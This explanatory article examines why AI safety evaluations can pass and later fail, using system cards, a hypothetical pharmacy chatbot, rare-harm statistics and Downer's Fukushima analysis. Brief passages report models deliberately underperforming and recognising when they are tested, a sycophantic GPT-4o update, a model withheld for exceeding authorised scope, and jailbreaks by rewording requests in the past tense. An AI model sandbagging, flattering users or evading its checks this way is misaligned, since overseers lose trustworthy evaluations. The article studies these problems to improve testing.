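# How developers and regulators explain AI safety problems that testing missed

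## What does it mean for an AI system to pass a safety evaluation?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can cause, or tends to cause, a specified kind of harm. The companies that build general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run these tests before they release a model and often continue afterwards. The harms range from helping with a chemical weapon to giving bad advice about a medicine. A system passes when the result does not block its release under the developer's or a regulator's stated criteria. Passing therefore does not prove that the system is safe. A post-deployment failure is a harmful or prohibited behaviour that then appears in real use, inside or outside the company.

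Whether a missed problem discredits a safety test depends on what the testers did and what they concluded, and both vary a good deal.

### The main kinds of test

The simplest kind of safety evaluation is a fixed question set. The developer collects hundreds or thousands of prompts, runs the model on each, and has people or a second AI model score the answers. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses one for messages about suicide and self-harm. On messages that carried a clear risk, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6%, 98.7% and 99.3% of the time. The messages were synthetic, with no conversation before them. Anthropic also left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed chatbot receives before the user's first message, to get a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies. That is a reasonable choice,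 but it means the system tested differed slightly from the one people use.

Fixed test sets are easy to repeat and make models easy to compare, but they are poor at testing follow-up questions. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper on how a model may refuse a request at first but comply after several more messages. Anthropic tests for this by having another AI model play the user and react to each answer, so the conversation can change direction as real ones do. Developers already report both kinds of test. The contents page of one Anthropic system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's evaluations and its reasons for release) lists single-message tests, tests with ambiguous requests and tests over many turns, with separate entries for child safety and eating disorders.

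In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the system misbehave, adjusting their approach based on its responses. They often look for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help it should refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, notes that the outcome depends on who is on the red team, their instructions, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues also warn against reading much into a search that finds nothing, because red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have little access or money.

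Dangerous-capability tests measure the worst that a model could do, such as walking a novice through making a weapon or breaking into a computer network, so testers prefer a version of the model that does not refuse. Safeguard tests examine the protections that the developer adds, such as refusal training or a filter on requests and answers. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that either test is misleading without the other, and they give a small demonstration on four models that are now old. They first tested the models' knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough to get past the filters, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the harmless questions correctly. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%, a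 difference that a capability test alone would have missed.

Small trials with users come last. In an A/B test, the developer gives the new version to a small share of its customers and compares their responses with those of other customers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the signals the company looks at: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. These signals measure what people like and may reveal little about harm, especially when a harmful answer is also pleasing. OpenAI also lists long informal sessions in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge whether its behaviour feels right.

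### Who runs the tests, and how a result stops a release

Developers do most of the testing of their own models. Government bodies also do some testing, but by invitation. The best known of these bodies is the UK's AI Security Institute. In September 2026, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. In the United States, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a June 2026 executive order allows developers to voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and states that this creates no power to license models. A bill that two members of Congress introduced in November would make the reviews compulsory.

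System cards are public, but government findings are harder to obtain. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the administration had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. By then, the American testing centre, a division of the Commerce Department, had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Congress began asking why, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

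Within a company, an evaluation result blocks a release when a written policy requires it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the Critical level could open unprecedented ones. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and it must meet the same requirement for a Critical model during development. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. What counts as "sufficiently" is a matter of judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises this, arguing that OpenAI offers no proof in advance that its safeguards will be enough and relies instead on the advisory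 group's opinion at the time.

The policy does have effects. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that internal evaluations and expert assessments could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. In September, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI was keeping a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, from the public because it did not stay reliably enough within the scope its users had authorised. A company can also restrict a release instead of refusing it entirely. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google withheld its Gemini 4 Argon model from the public and gave it a restricted release. Companies can also hold models back without pointing to a failed test. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is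 pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety measures could keep pace with development.

A model can, however, do badly on some evaluations and still be approved for launch. In its 2025 account, OpenAI wrote that it had used its tests for deception and hallucination (making things up) more to track progress than to stop a launch.

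### A pass is a conditional claim

A hypothetical pharmacy chain plans to put a chatbot called Galen on its website to answer questions about medicines. Before the launch, the chain's engineers give version 3.1 a test of 1,000 questions about doses, each a single message in English. A second AI model marks every answer safe or unsafe. The chain has decided to launch Galen if no more than five answers are marked unsafe. The second model marks three unsafe, so the chain launches Galen.

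The engineers know that version 3.1 of Galen, given those 1,000 questions, produced three answers that this particular judge marked unsafe, and that the chain had decided beforehand to accept as many as five. The verdict may change with a different version, set of questions, judge or limit. The chain's press office will probably announce that Galen has passed its safety tests, which is a broader claim than what the engineers found.

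Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that evaluators test a frozen snapshot of a model, so their result holds only until the next update. If a company installs a new version of its website chatbot after the evaluation, that version is untested, however small the update. A model that kept learning from customers would gradually stop matching its test result. The initiative adds that the leading models did not yet learn in this way at any scale.

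Galen's customers will misspell drug names, write in Polish, or bury the question in a long story about a sick child. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three conditions that must hold before test results can support conclusions about real use. The sample must be large enough to show a difference that matters. The test inputs must resemble what users will send. Good behaviour must also extend beyond the test items, since otherwise the model may only have learned to pass the test. Galen's engineers have not yet done anything to establish the second or third condition.

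A system's safety score can depend as much on the scoring rule as on its answers. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected health and financial advice from three leading models and had an AI judge rate its safety on a seven-point scale. When the judge knew nothing about the person asking, the advice scored 5, or "safe". When the judge also saw the profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone poor, isolated or chronically ill, the same advice scored 3, or "somewhat unsafe". The study is exploratory and did not systematically check the judge against human raters, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but scores fell for all three models and both subjects. A crude rule can also reward too much caution. Business Standard notes that a model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test of refusal rates but would not help a person in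 crisis.

The result of an evaluation also depends on where the threshold is set. In their demonstration, Bowen and colleagues set the threshold for worrying chemical knowledge at 60% correct answers, a figure they acknowledge is arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55%, which counted as reassuring, but the same score would have counted as worrying if the threshold had been 50%.

Failing a safety test supports a firmer conclusion than passing one. If Galen recommends a lethal dose even once during the test, that is enough to show that it can do so, at least under those conditions. It does not show how often Galen will do so with real customers. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) distinguishes claims that a model can do something from claims about how common the behaviour is in deployment, and holds that test results alone do not warrant the second kind.

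### The evaluation gap

The evaluation gap is the difference between how a system behaves in tests and how it behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues count it among the main obstacles to managing AI risk and trace it to three limitations of current methods.

Many tests do not measure what they are meant to measure. On a multiple-choice exam, for instance, a model can find the right answer by a shortcut, in which case the score overstates what it understands. Some dangerous abilities are awkward to test because the tester would have to have the model do the dangerous task. In experiments, models have also performed below their ability while being evaluated, and they can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which is called evaluation awareness.

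Even good benchmark scores are weak predictors of how models behave with real users. In one study, researchers retrained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores barely changed. Another study, in a medical setting, found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers among more than 300,000 real interactions with models that had scored well.

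Safety evaluations are also limited because nobody can foresee every way a system might fail. The report gives the example of researchers who got past models' safety training just by putting harmful requests into the past tense.

Some of these limitations are easier to overcome than others. Researchers did measure the errors in the warm-model study, so a developer who had thought to test for them could presumably have found them before release, although Bengio and colleagues take the study to imply that some harms surface only during deployment. The past-tense trick is a harder problem because, even after a developer adds past-tense requests to the test set, there will be some other phrasing that no one has tried.

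### Five ways to pass and then fail

Suppose that a month after launch, a customer follows Galen's advice and ends up in hospital. Newspapers correctly report that Galen had passed its safety test. The same report would be correct in five quite different situations.

In one case, the test covered the kind of harm that occurred but didn't reveal the problem. The customer asked how much of a common painkiller to take. The 1,000 test questions included many like it, and the engineers saw nothing wrong. Perhaps their questions were too easy, or the judge passed unsafe answers. This case is the most direct evidence against the test, but a single incident may not be enough to show that the test was flawed. The chain had agreed to tolerate five unsafe answers in 1,000, so an occasional unsafe answer is within that limit. There would be good reason to doubt the test if unsafe answers turned out to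 be much more common in use than they were in testing.

A system can also pass its tests and then cause a harm that none of them covered. Galen told the customer that he could stop taking his antidepressants since he was feeling better, but the engineers had tested only doses. Their dosing test may be excellent. The fault lies in the choice of what to test, so it reflects on the whole set of tests and the people who put it together. OpenAI was in roughly this position in April 2025, when it released an update of GPT-4o that flattered and agreed with its users excessively. Its release checks did not include an evaluation for that behaviour.

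The system or its use may have changed after the test. The chain may have installed version 3.2 or connected Galen to customers' prescription records, or a hospital may have begun sending its discharged patients to the website. The original result can still be correct for the system that was tested, but it is not evidence about the altered system, and the question is why nobody ran the test again. A developer who expects frequent updates and plans no retest has a bad testing programme, even if each test in it is good.

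The engineers may also not have run the test as specified. They may have used only 200 of the 1,000 questions because they were short of time, or run Galen with a filter that the website version lacks, or the test questions may have been in Galen's training data. In any of these cases, Galen never validly passed, and the failure is not evidence for or against the test's design. But if competent people keep running a test incorrectly, the difficulty of running it properly is a defect of the test.

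In the last example, the chain knew about the problem before launch. The engineers reported that all three unsafe answers concerned children's doses, and a manager read the report and approved the launch because three was below the threshold of five. The test found the problem, so the chain needs to defend the threshold and the decision to treat an error about a child's dose like any other error. Bengio and colleagues observe that there is no established mechanism for checking such decisions by developers before a release.

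Real cases can fit more than one of these explanations. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had sensed that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway, so the missing test was only part of what happened. Outsiders can rarely tell from the failure alone which explanation is true. They would need the test questions, the exact version and settings tested, the logs of the run, and whatever the person who approved the release had read. Developers have these records and, as Bengio and colleagues point out, keep much of this kind of information to themselves. So the company that has to explain a failure usually also holds most of the evidence others would need to check its explanation.

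## How much can a clean test result show about rare harms?

A test result is clean when the testers see no harmful output. Developers cite clean results when they release a model, and if a harm appears later, they may say it was too rare for the test to catch. Whether that is true depends mainly on the harm's rate and the number of test inputs, so anyone with both numbers can check.

### The chance of a clean result

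Suppose the pharmacy chain's engineers test a new version of Galen with 520 questions about doses, and none of its answers is harmful. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has the same number of prompts. Suppose also that other pharmacies have adopted Galen, so it now answers a million dose questions a day.

Galen's harm rate, p, is the share of dose questions that get a harmful answer, so each test question has a probability of 1 − p of getting a harmless one. If the questions are independent, meaning that the result on one doesn't affect the likelihood of any other result, the chance that all n answers are harmless is those probabilities multiplied together, or (1 − p)^n. With 520 questions and a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of a clean result is 0.9999^520, or about 95%. The engineers would probably see nothing wrong, and Galen would go on to give about 100 harmful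 answers a day.

The engineers do not know p, but they can work out how high it could plausibly be. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 520 questions, the bound is just under 0.6%, or about 1 in 174, which would mean about 5,700 harmful answers a day at a million questions a day. The clean result is good evidence against a rate worse than that, but the engineers can barely use it to distinguish 100 harmful answers a day from none. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 clean answers.

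The rule comes from medicine, where the statistician Hanley set it out in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied it to published reports on keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gall bladder. None of the reports included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%. The smallest series therefore provided very little evidence about whether the operation was safe.

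An upper bound is also a poor estimate of the actual rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the 95% bound out of caution can backfire in later calculations, and recommend using all the information available. If Galen's previous version gave one harmful answer in 20,000 over a year of use, that rate gives the engineers a much better starting point than 0.6%.

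The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but in real test sets they often aren't. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July 2026 preprint by Bandana Kaur of the security company APIsec's research laboratory, gives the standard correction. If test writers produce m questions from each template and results within a template have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of questions is the total, n, divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten questions per template and a correlation of only 0.1, Galen's 520 questions are equivalent to about 274 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 1.1%. Kaur describes the correction as a first approximation.

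The strength of a clean result also depends on how many harmful answers the judge catches. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers, whenever a study reports no harms, to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If Galen's AI judge misses half of the harmful answers, the upper bound on the true harm rate doubles.

### What a clean result and a single failure are worth as evidence

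The rule of three sets an upper limit on the harm rate, but statisticians use the likelihood ratio to measure how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. This ratio is the probability of the result if the riskier of two possibilities about the model is true, divided by its probability if the safer one is true. A ratio below 1 favours the safer possibility, a ratio above 1 favours the riskier one, and a ratio of 1 favours neither. Multiplying the odds of the riskier possibility before the test by the ratio gives its odds after the test.

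Kaur applies this to a test of 520 prompts, comparing a harm rate of 0.1% with one of 0.05%. The chance of a clean result is 59.4% at the higher rate and 77.1% at the lower, a ratio of 0.77. If the engineers had thought the two rates equally likely, a clean result would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 44%. The chance of exactly one harmful output is 30.9% at the higher rate and 20.1% at the lower, a ratio of 1.54, so that result would raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 61%. Both of Kaur's ratios are correct, and neither a clean result nor a single harmful output is strong evidence for one rate over the other.

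The same calculation at other rates, always with 520 prompts, gives the following ratios.

| Harm rates compared | Clean result | Exactly one harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

At a harm rate of 1%, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful output. A model with that rate would give about five harmful answers in 520, so a clean result would be surprising, and a model with half the rate would be about 14 times as likely to produce one. At 0.01%, a model with either that rate or half of it would nearly always produce a clean result, so getting one is almost no evidence of which rate the model has. A single harmful output remains informative however rare the harm is, because a model with twice the rate is about twice as likely to produce one.

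Kaur is right that a clean result can outweigh a single failure here, but the claim is easy to misread. When the higher rate is 1%, one harmful output also favours the safer model, though less strongly, because either model would usually have produced more than one. With 520 prompts, a single failure counts against the model and is outweighed by a clean result only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. The ratios also concern only how often a model causes harm, not whether it can.

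The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and does not depend on the preprint's authority, but the harm rates are assumptions. Kaur concludes that public test sets are large enough for common harms and far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. However, the actual rates of catastrophic harms remain largely unmeasured.

### Better tests and longer tests

A developer can make a clean result more convincing by adding prompts, but the number needed rises quickly as the harm gets rarer. If one model has half the harm rate of another, shifting the odds tenfold towards the tested model being the safer one takes 458 clean answers when the higher rate is 1%, and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. It is often less work to find a test on which safe and unsafe models give very different results.

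A hypothetical red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break Galen, the likelihood ratio is 10% divided by 90%, or 0.11. In Kaur's comparison of 0.1% with 0.05%, about 4,400 clean prompts would provide as much evidence. A second red team also breaks 90% of unsafe models, but it breaks 85% of safe ones. Its failure to break Galen has a ratio of 0.67, and even five separate failures are weaker evidence than one from the first team. Judging what a red team's failure means therefore requires knowing how often it breaks safe models as well as unsafe ones.

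Kaur chose these percentages as illustrations. To measure real ones, a developer would have to try the red team on models it knows are unsafe and on others it knows are acceptable. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build unsafe reference models but almost never report how often their red teams break them. An attacker's campaign of a hundred messages, each responding to the last answer, counts as one trial because the messages are not independent.

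Developers can also learn more from each prompt by sampling many answers to it. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a harmless answer many times and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they sampled one answer to each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000. Some of that rise may come from mistakes by the AI model that judged the answers. A judge that wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful would flag about 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. Even so, testing one answer per prompt can clearly miss harmful ones.

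Sampling every prompt 10,000 times takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample answers from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the unsafe version is a thousand times as likely to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts for a thousandth. With about 500 samples, they could estimate harm probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually have contained no harmful answers. The method requires access to the model's internal parameters, which outside testers usually don't have for closed models, though the developers do. The experiments also covered only single questions and models that do not reason at length before answering.

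*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to calculate a lower bound on the probability that a model will give a harmful answer to a prompt. After a clean result, ordinary sampling gives a lower bound of zero, so it cannot show that a harm is possible. The paper's method searches the tree of possible answers word by word, concentrating on branches that look likely to turn harmful, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The search may miss others, so the true probability is guaranteed to be at least this sum, provided that the judge is right about which answers are harmful. The bound applies to one prompt at a time, so it is not a harm rate for a product, but a developer could use it to discover that a prompt with a clean record can still produce a harmful answer.

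Forecasting is another way to address the difference in scale between testing and use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a test can miss failures even when its inputs are exactly like those in real use, because it has far fewer of them. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, then apply a statistical model of extreme values to the ten most dangerous prompts to predict how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their predictions about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their wider set of misuse experiments, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time. They tested it only up to a thousandfold increase in scale, and most of the experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful answer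 rather than the chance of any harmful answer.

Some of these methods were not available to developers whose models failed a few years ago. A developer releasing a model now has less excuse for relying on a single answer to each prompt when testing for a rare and serious harm.

### Inputs that the test did not contain

Everything so far assumes the test inputs resemble those the model will receive in use. If they don't, a clean result sets no limit on the harm rate in use, however many prompts are tested. Suppose one dose question in a hundred comes from a parent who gives a child's weight in pounds, and Galen gets a tenth of these dangerously wrong. The overall harm rate would be 0.1%, or 1,000 harmful answers a day. If all the test questions give weights in kilograms, the engineers could ask a million of them and never see the problem.

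Kaur compared two public test sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that real people had asked chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real questions. This is unsurprising because the designers of both sets wanted to imitate attackers, and most people are not attackers. A clean result on either set is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use. Kaur concedes that the comparison does not show how closely the prompts match real attacks. A developer can take test inputs from real conversations instead, but people will ask a new model new things and attackers will adapt to it.

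Good results must also hold for inputs that nobody has tried, including new wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword each harmful request 25 times, keeping its meaning and without trying to trick the model being tested. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer. For the most dangerous rewording, which asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the chance was 28%. This was the worst of 25 rewordings, so the typical change was smaller, but a tester who had sampled only the original wording would have had good reason to think the model was safe.

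A developer can hold back some rewordings and types of attack until the end, then compare the model's results on them with its results on the familiar test. Much worse results on the held-back material would mean that the familiar test had made the model look safer than it was.

### When "it was too rare to catch" is a sound explanation

In May 2024, Google's search engine began showing US users AI-written summaries called AI Overviews. One answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" with material from a satirical article, and another passed on a forum user's suggestion of using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Google said in *AI Overviews*, a post from the end of that month, that it had tested the feature extensively with red teaming, samples of typical queries and trials on live traffic, but that nothing was quite like having millions of people use it. It said it had found content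 policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries, and that some errors were inevitable with billions of queries a day.

For the policy violations, this is a reasonable explanation if the figure is right. At a rate of one in 7 million, testers would need about 21 million queries to have a 95% chance of seeing a single violation. But the figure covers only harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited content, and Google gave no rate for answers that were merely wrong. Google explained the rock answer by saying that practically nobody had asked the question before. That is a weaker excuse, because the system's inability to recognise a joke was a general weakness, even though the exact question was new. A few hundred questions with satirical articles among their search results might well have exposed it. Google found patterns in the errors and responded with more than a dozen changes,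 including limits on satire and on content from users.

A harm rate depends on which interactions go into the denominator. If 100 out of a million answers to dose questions were harmful, the rate was 1 in 10,000, and Galen's engineers could fairly say that a test of 520 questions was unlikely to reveal the problem. But if all 100 concerned children, and parents asked only 5,000 of the million questions, the rate for children's doses was 2%. A test of 520 questions about children would then have had less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of finding no harmful answers, and the engineers' mistake would have been to ask too few questions about children.

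The explanation also depends on what testing the developer could reasonably have done. The more serious the harm, the more evidence a developer needs before release. Kaur describes a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If the regulator initially considers the riskier and safer possibilities equally likely, a clean result must shift the odds a hundredfold, which takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. A developer who cannot run that many would need a test that better distinguishes the two possibilities or another kind of evidence, such as proof that a filter reliably blocks the harmful answer.

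Drug regulators say in advance that trials can miss rare harms. According to guidance from the FDA, the American drug regulator, safety trials before approval are not expected to characterise side effects that occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. The guideline covers drugs for long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening, and three regulatory agencies endorsed it in October 1994 (Federal Register, 1995). When a rarer side effect appears after approval, a company can say that the trials were too small to reveal it without revising its earlier claims about them. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators expect companies to apply the rule of three to side effects that never appeared in trials, although this can make a side effect look more common than it is.

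AI developers could do the same, since they know the number of prompts and can calculate the upper bound before release. Kaur looked at nine public documents about leading models and found only one harm measurement that gave exact numbers of both harmful results and trials. A developer who reports a clean result on 520 prompts can say that the harm rate is probably below 0.6%, if the prompts are independent and representative. The developer cannot say that the harm does not occur, or that it occurs less than once in 10,000 conversations. A developer who made either claim and later explains that the harm was too rare to catch is also admitting that the claim had too little evidence.

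Passing the same 520 questions after a repair is also almost no evidence that the repair worked. If Galen gave a harmful answer to 1 in 10,000 questions before the repair, it already had a 95% chance of passing.

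## How does an assessment keep its credibility after a failure?

Arithmetic can show whether a harm was too rare for a test to catch, but most explanations of a missed failure don't depend on sample size. In *Disowning Fukushima* (2013), John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, sorted these explanations into four kinds. In March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan sent a tsunami into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. The water disabled the backup generators, and without power for cooling, three reactors melted down. Experts had promised for decades that Japanese reactors were safe, and Downer asked how their assurances could stay credible after the meltdowns.

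### One accident in 100,000 years

Before 2011, an often-cited estimate was one severe accident per 100,000 reactor-years. (A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.) Engineers produce such figures by probabilistic risk assessment, in which they estimate how often each part of a plant fails and combine the estimates into a rate for the whole. If a cooling pump and its backup each fail 1% of the time, independently of each other, both will fail at once 0.01% of the time. Multiplying like this soon gives very small numbers, but they are wrong if a single event, such as a flood, can disable both pumps.

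The method had critics from the start. Downer recounts that Brookhaven National Laboratory, the American regulator's preferred contractor for its landmark 1975 study, thought it "charlatanism" to predict probabilities from so little data. The regulator found another contractor. In 1978, a review group sponsored by the regulator found that people were misusing the method to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable, but the method still became central to nuclear regulation.

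Meltdowns have been much more frequent than the assessed figure of one in 100,000 reactor-years implies. *In the Shadow of Tomioka* (Downer, 2014) cites one estimate of a serious meltdown every 3,000 reactor-years and another of one every 1,300 to 3,600, depending on what counts as an accident. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima alone make three accidents by 2011, counting Fukushima as one. If the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years by then, the assessed rate would give an expected 0.15 accidents and about a 1 in 2,000 chance of three or more. Downer grants that the assessments could in theory have been right and Japan unlucky, but points out that the accident should still lower our confidence in them.

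Yet the accident did little to slow plans for new reactors. Germany decided to abandon nuclear power, but the number of reactors proposed, planned or under construction worldwide rose from 547 before the accident to 558 a year later. Downer takes this as a sign of continued confidence, but the evidence is indirect, because a government that doubts the calculations may still build reactors for the electricity.

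### Why a failure does not refute an assessment by itself

Downer gives the example of an amateur scientist who measures the boiling point of water and gets 98 degrees Celsius. She is more likely to have a faulty thermometer than to have refuted the claim that water boils at 100 degrees.

The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine gave the general version of this argument, which philosophers call the Duhem–Quine problem. A claim predicts an observation only with the help of other assumptions, known as auxiliary assumptions. For example, the claim that water boils at 100°C predicts that a thermometer in boiling water will read 100°C only if the thermometer works, the water is pure and the air pressure is normal. If the thermometer reads 98°C, the claim or at least one of the assumptions is false, but we can't tell from the reading which one. Anyone who wants to keep the claim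 can blame an assumption.

Karl Popper is remembered for demanding the opposite, that people discard a claim once experience contradicts it. A strict follower of Popper would treat Fukushima as proof that nuclear reliability assessments are inaccurate. Downer takes a position between the two. He argues that scientists and regulators are right not to drop a theory at the first contrary evidence, but that at some point the evidence becomes too strong to explain away, even if not everyone agrees.

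The amateur doesn't have to choose between the two philosophies. She can try a second thermometer or look up her altitude, since water boils at about 98°C at 600 metres above sea level. Blaming an assumption for a failed prediction is reasonable when there is separate evidence against the assumption. Without that evidence, the explanation could still be true, but the only reason to believe it is that it saves the original claim.

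### The interpretive defence

The interpretive defence is the claim that the assessment did not fail, because the event was outside the scope of its assurances or does not count as a failure. What counts as a failure is partly open to interpretation. Engineers expect fuses to blow and valves to break, and they put reactors inside containment structures so that worse faults do not harm the public. If the containment holds after a fault that nobody foresaw, they can plausibly say the plant worked as designed.

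After the Fukushima accident, defenders of the assessments said the tsunami was "beyond design basis", meaning that it exceeded the conditions engineers had assumed the plant would have to withstand. The American Nuclear Society suggested that the plant's performance could even count as a success, given that the original design had not considered a natural disaster on that scale. A writer in the *New American* magazine pointed out that the wave was an estimated 49 feet high and the backup generators stood only 33 feet above sea level.

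This is a good defence of the people who built the plant, as Downer accepts, because they could only follow the specifications they were given. It may also defend a narrow certificate. If an assessor certifies that a plant can survive a ten-metre flood and a twenty-metre flood destroys it, the certificate was correct. But the public had heard that severe accidents would almost never happen, a claim that depends on how often floods exceed ten metres. Choosing the design basis is part of assessing the risk. Downer therefore sees calling an event "beyond design basis" as an admission that an essential part of the assessment was wrong.

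Even Collins (2022), a critic of Downer who writes that he spent his working life in the nuclear industry, agrees on this point. In *Is Nuclear Power Safe?*, he calls the distinction "just semantics" because the assessors can still be at fault for leaving a condition out of the design basis.

There was also evidence that this design basis was too low. Geologists knew that a similar tsunami had struck the area in 869, and their data indicated that such waves came about once every thousand years. If such a wave would have disabled the plant, the yearly risk from tsunamis alone was about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the often-cited figure for severe accidents of every kind.

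### The relevance defence

In 1983, the head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote that the design of a Soviet reactor type made a meltdown like the one at Three Mile Island "practically impossible". Three years later, a reactor of that type was destroyed at Chernobyl. Many Western officials later called it "a Soviet accident, not a nuclear accident". They were using the relevance defence, the claim that one failed assessment has no bearing on others.

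After Fukushima, some commentators stressed the plant's age. The journalist George Monbiot wrote that using a 40-year-old plant to argue against modern ones was like using the Hindenburg disaster to argue against modern air travel. Others blamed Japanese institutions, pointing out that the nuclear regulator answered to a ministry that also promoted nuclear energy.

The Fukushima Daiichi plant's age and Japan's unfinished safety review may well have mattered in the 2011 accident. The newer Fukushima Daini plant nearby did not fail in the same tsunami. According to the National Research Council's *Appendix I* (2014), the Japanese regulator had asked every operator to review the earthquakes its plants were designed to withstand, but the review was unfinished in 2011. A country that had completed such a review could fairly say that its assessments were better on this point.

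Downer doubts that Fukushima was so unusual. The American company General Electric designed its reactors, and 23 American plants still used the same design. Regulators had also reassessed these reactors over the years with updated methods and declared them safe, so the age of the original assessment does little to explain its failure. In August 2011, an earthquake in Virginia exceeded what the engineers of the North Anna nuclear plant had designed for.

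Downer also objects more generally that if a weak regulator makes a meltdown more likely, the calculation should include the quality of the regulator. Anyone who argues that an accident was unrepresentative is therefore naming a risk factor that the assessors left out. This means the calculations were incomplete everywhere, but not necessarily equally wrong everywhere. The omission does little harm in a country with a good regulator. But someone has to identify those countries before an accident, and Japan had a first-class reputation for managing complex engineering before 2011.

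### The compliance defence

The Japanese parliament's official inquiry called Fukushima a man-made disaster. Newspapers reported that TEPCO, the plant's operator, had for years covered up rule breaches and data about cracks in important pipes. These findings support the compliance defence, the claim that the assessment was sound but people broke the rules it assumed they would follow. Every assessment includes conditions such as proper maintenance, and an assessor can reasonably object when an operator ignores them. Downer accepts that there is compelling evidence that errors and misconduct contributed to the disaster.

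Downer objects that assessors have no good reason to assume perfect compliance. Researchers have studied rule-breaking in complex organisations for decades, and he finds it hard to imagine any institution where everyone always follows every rule. If people predictably break rules, ignoring this is the same sort of mistake as misjudging how often earthquakes happen.

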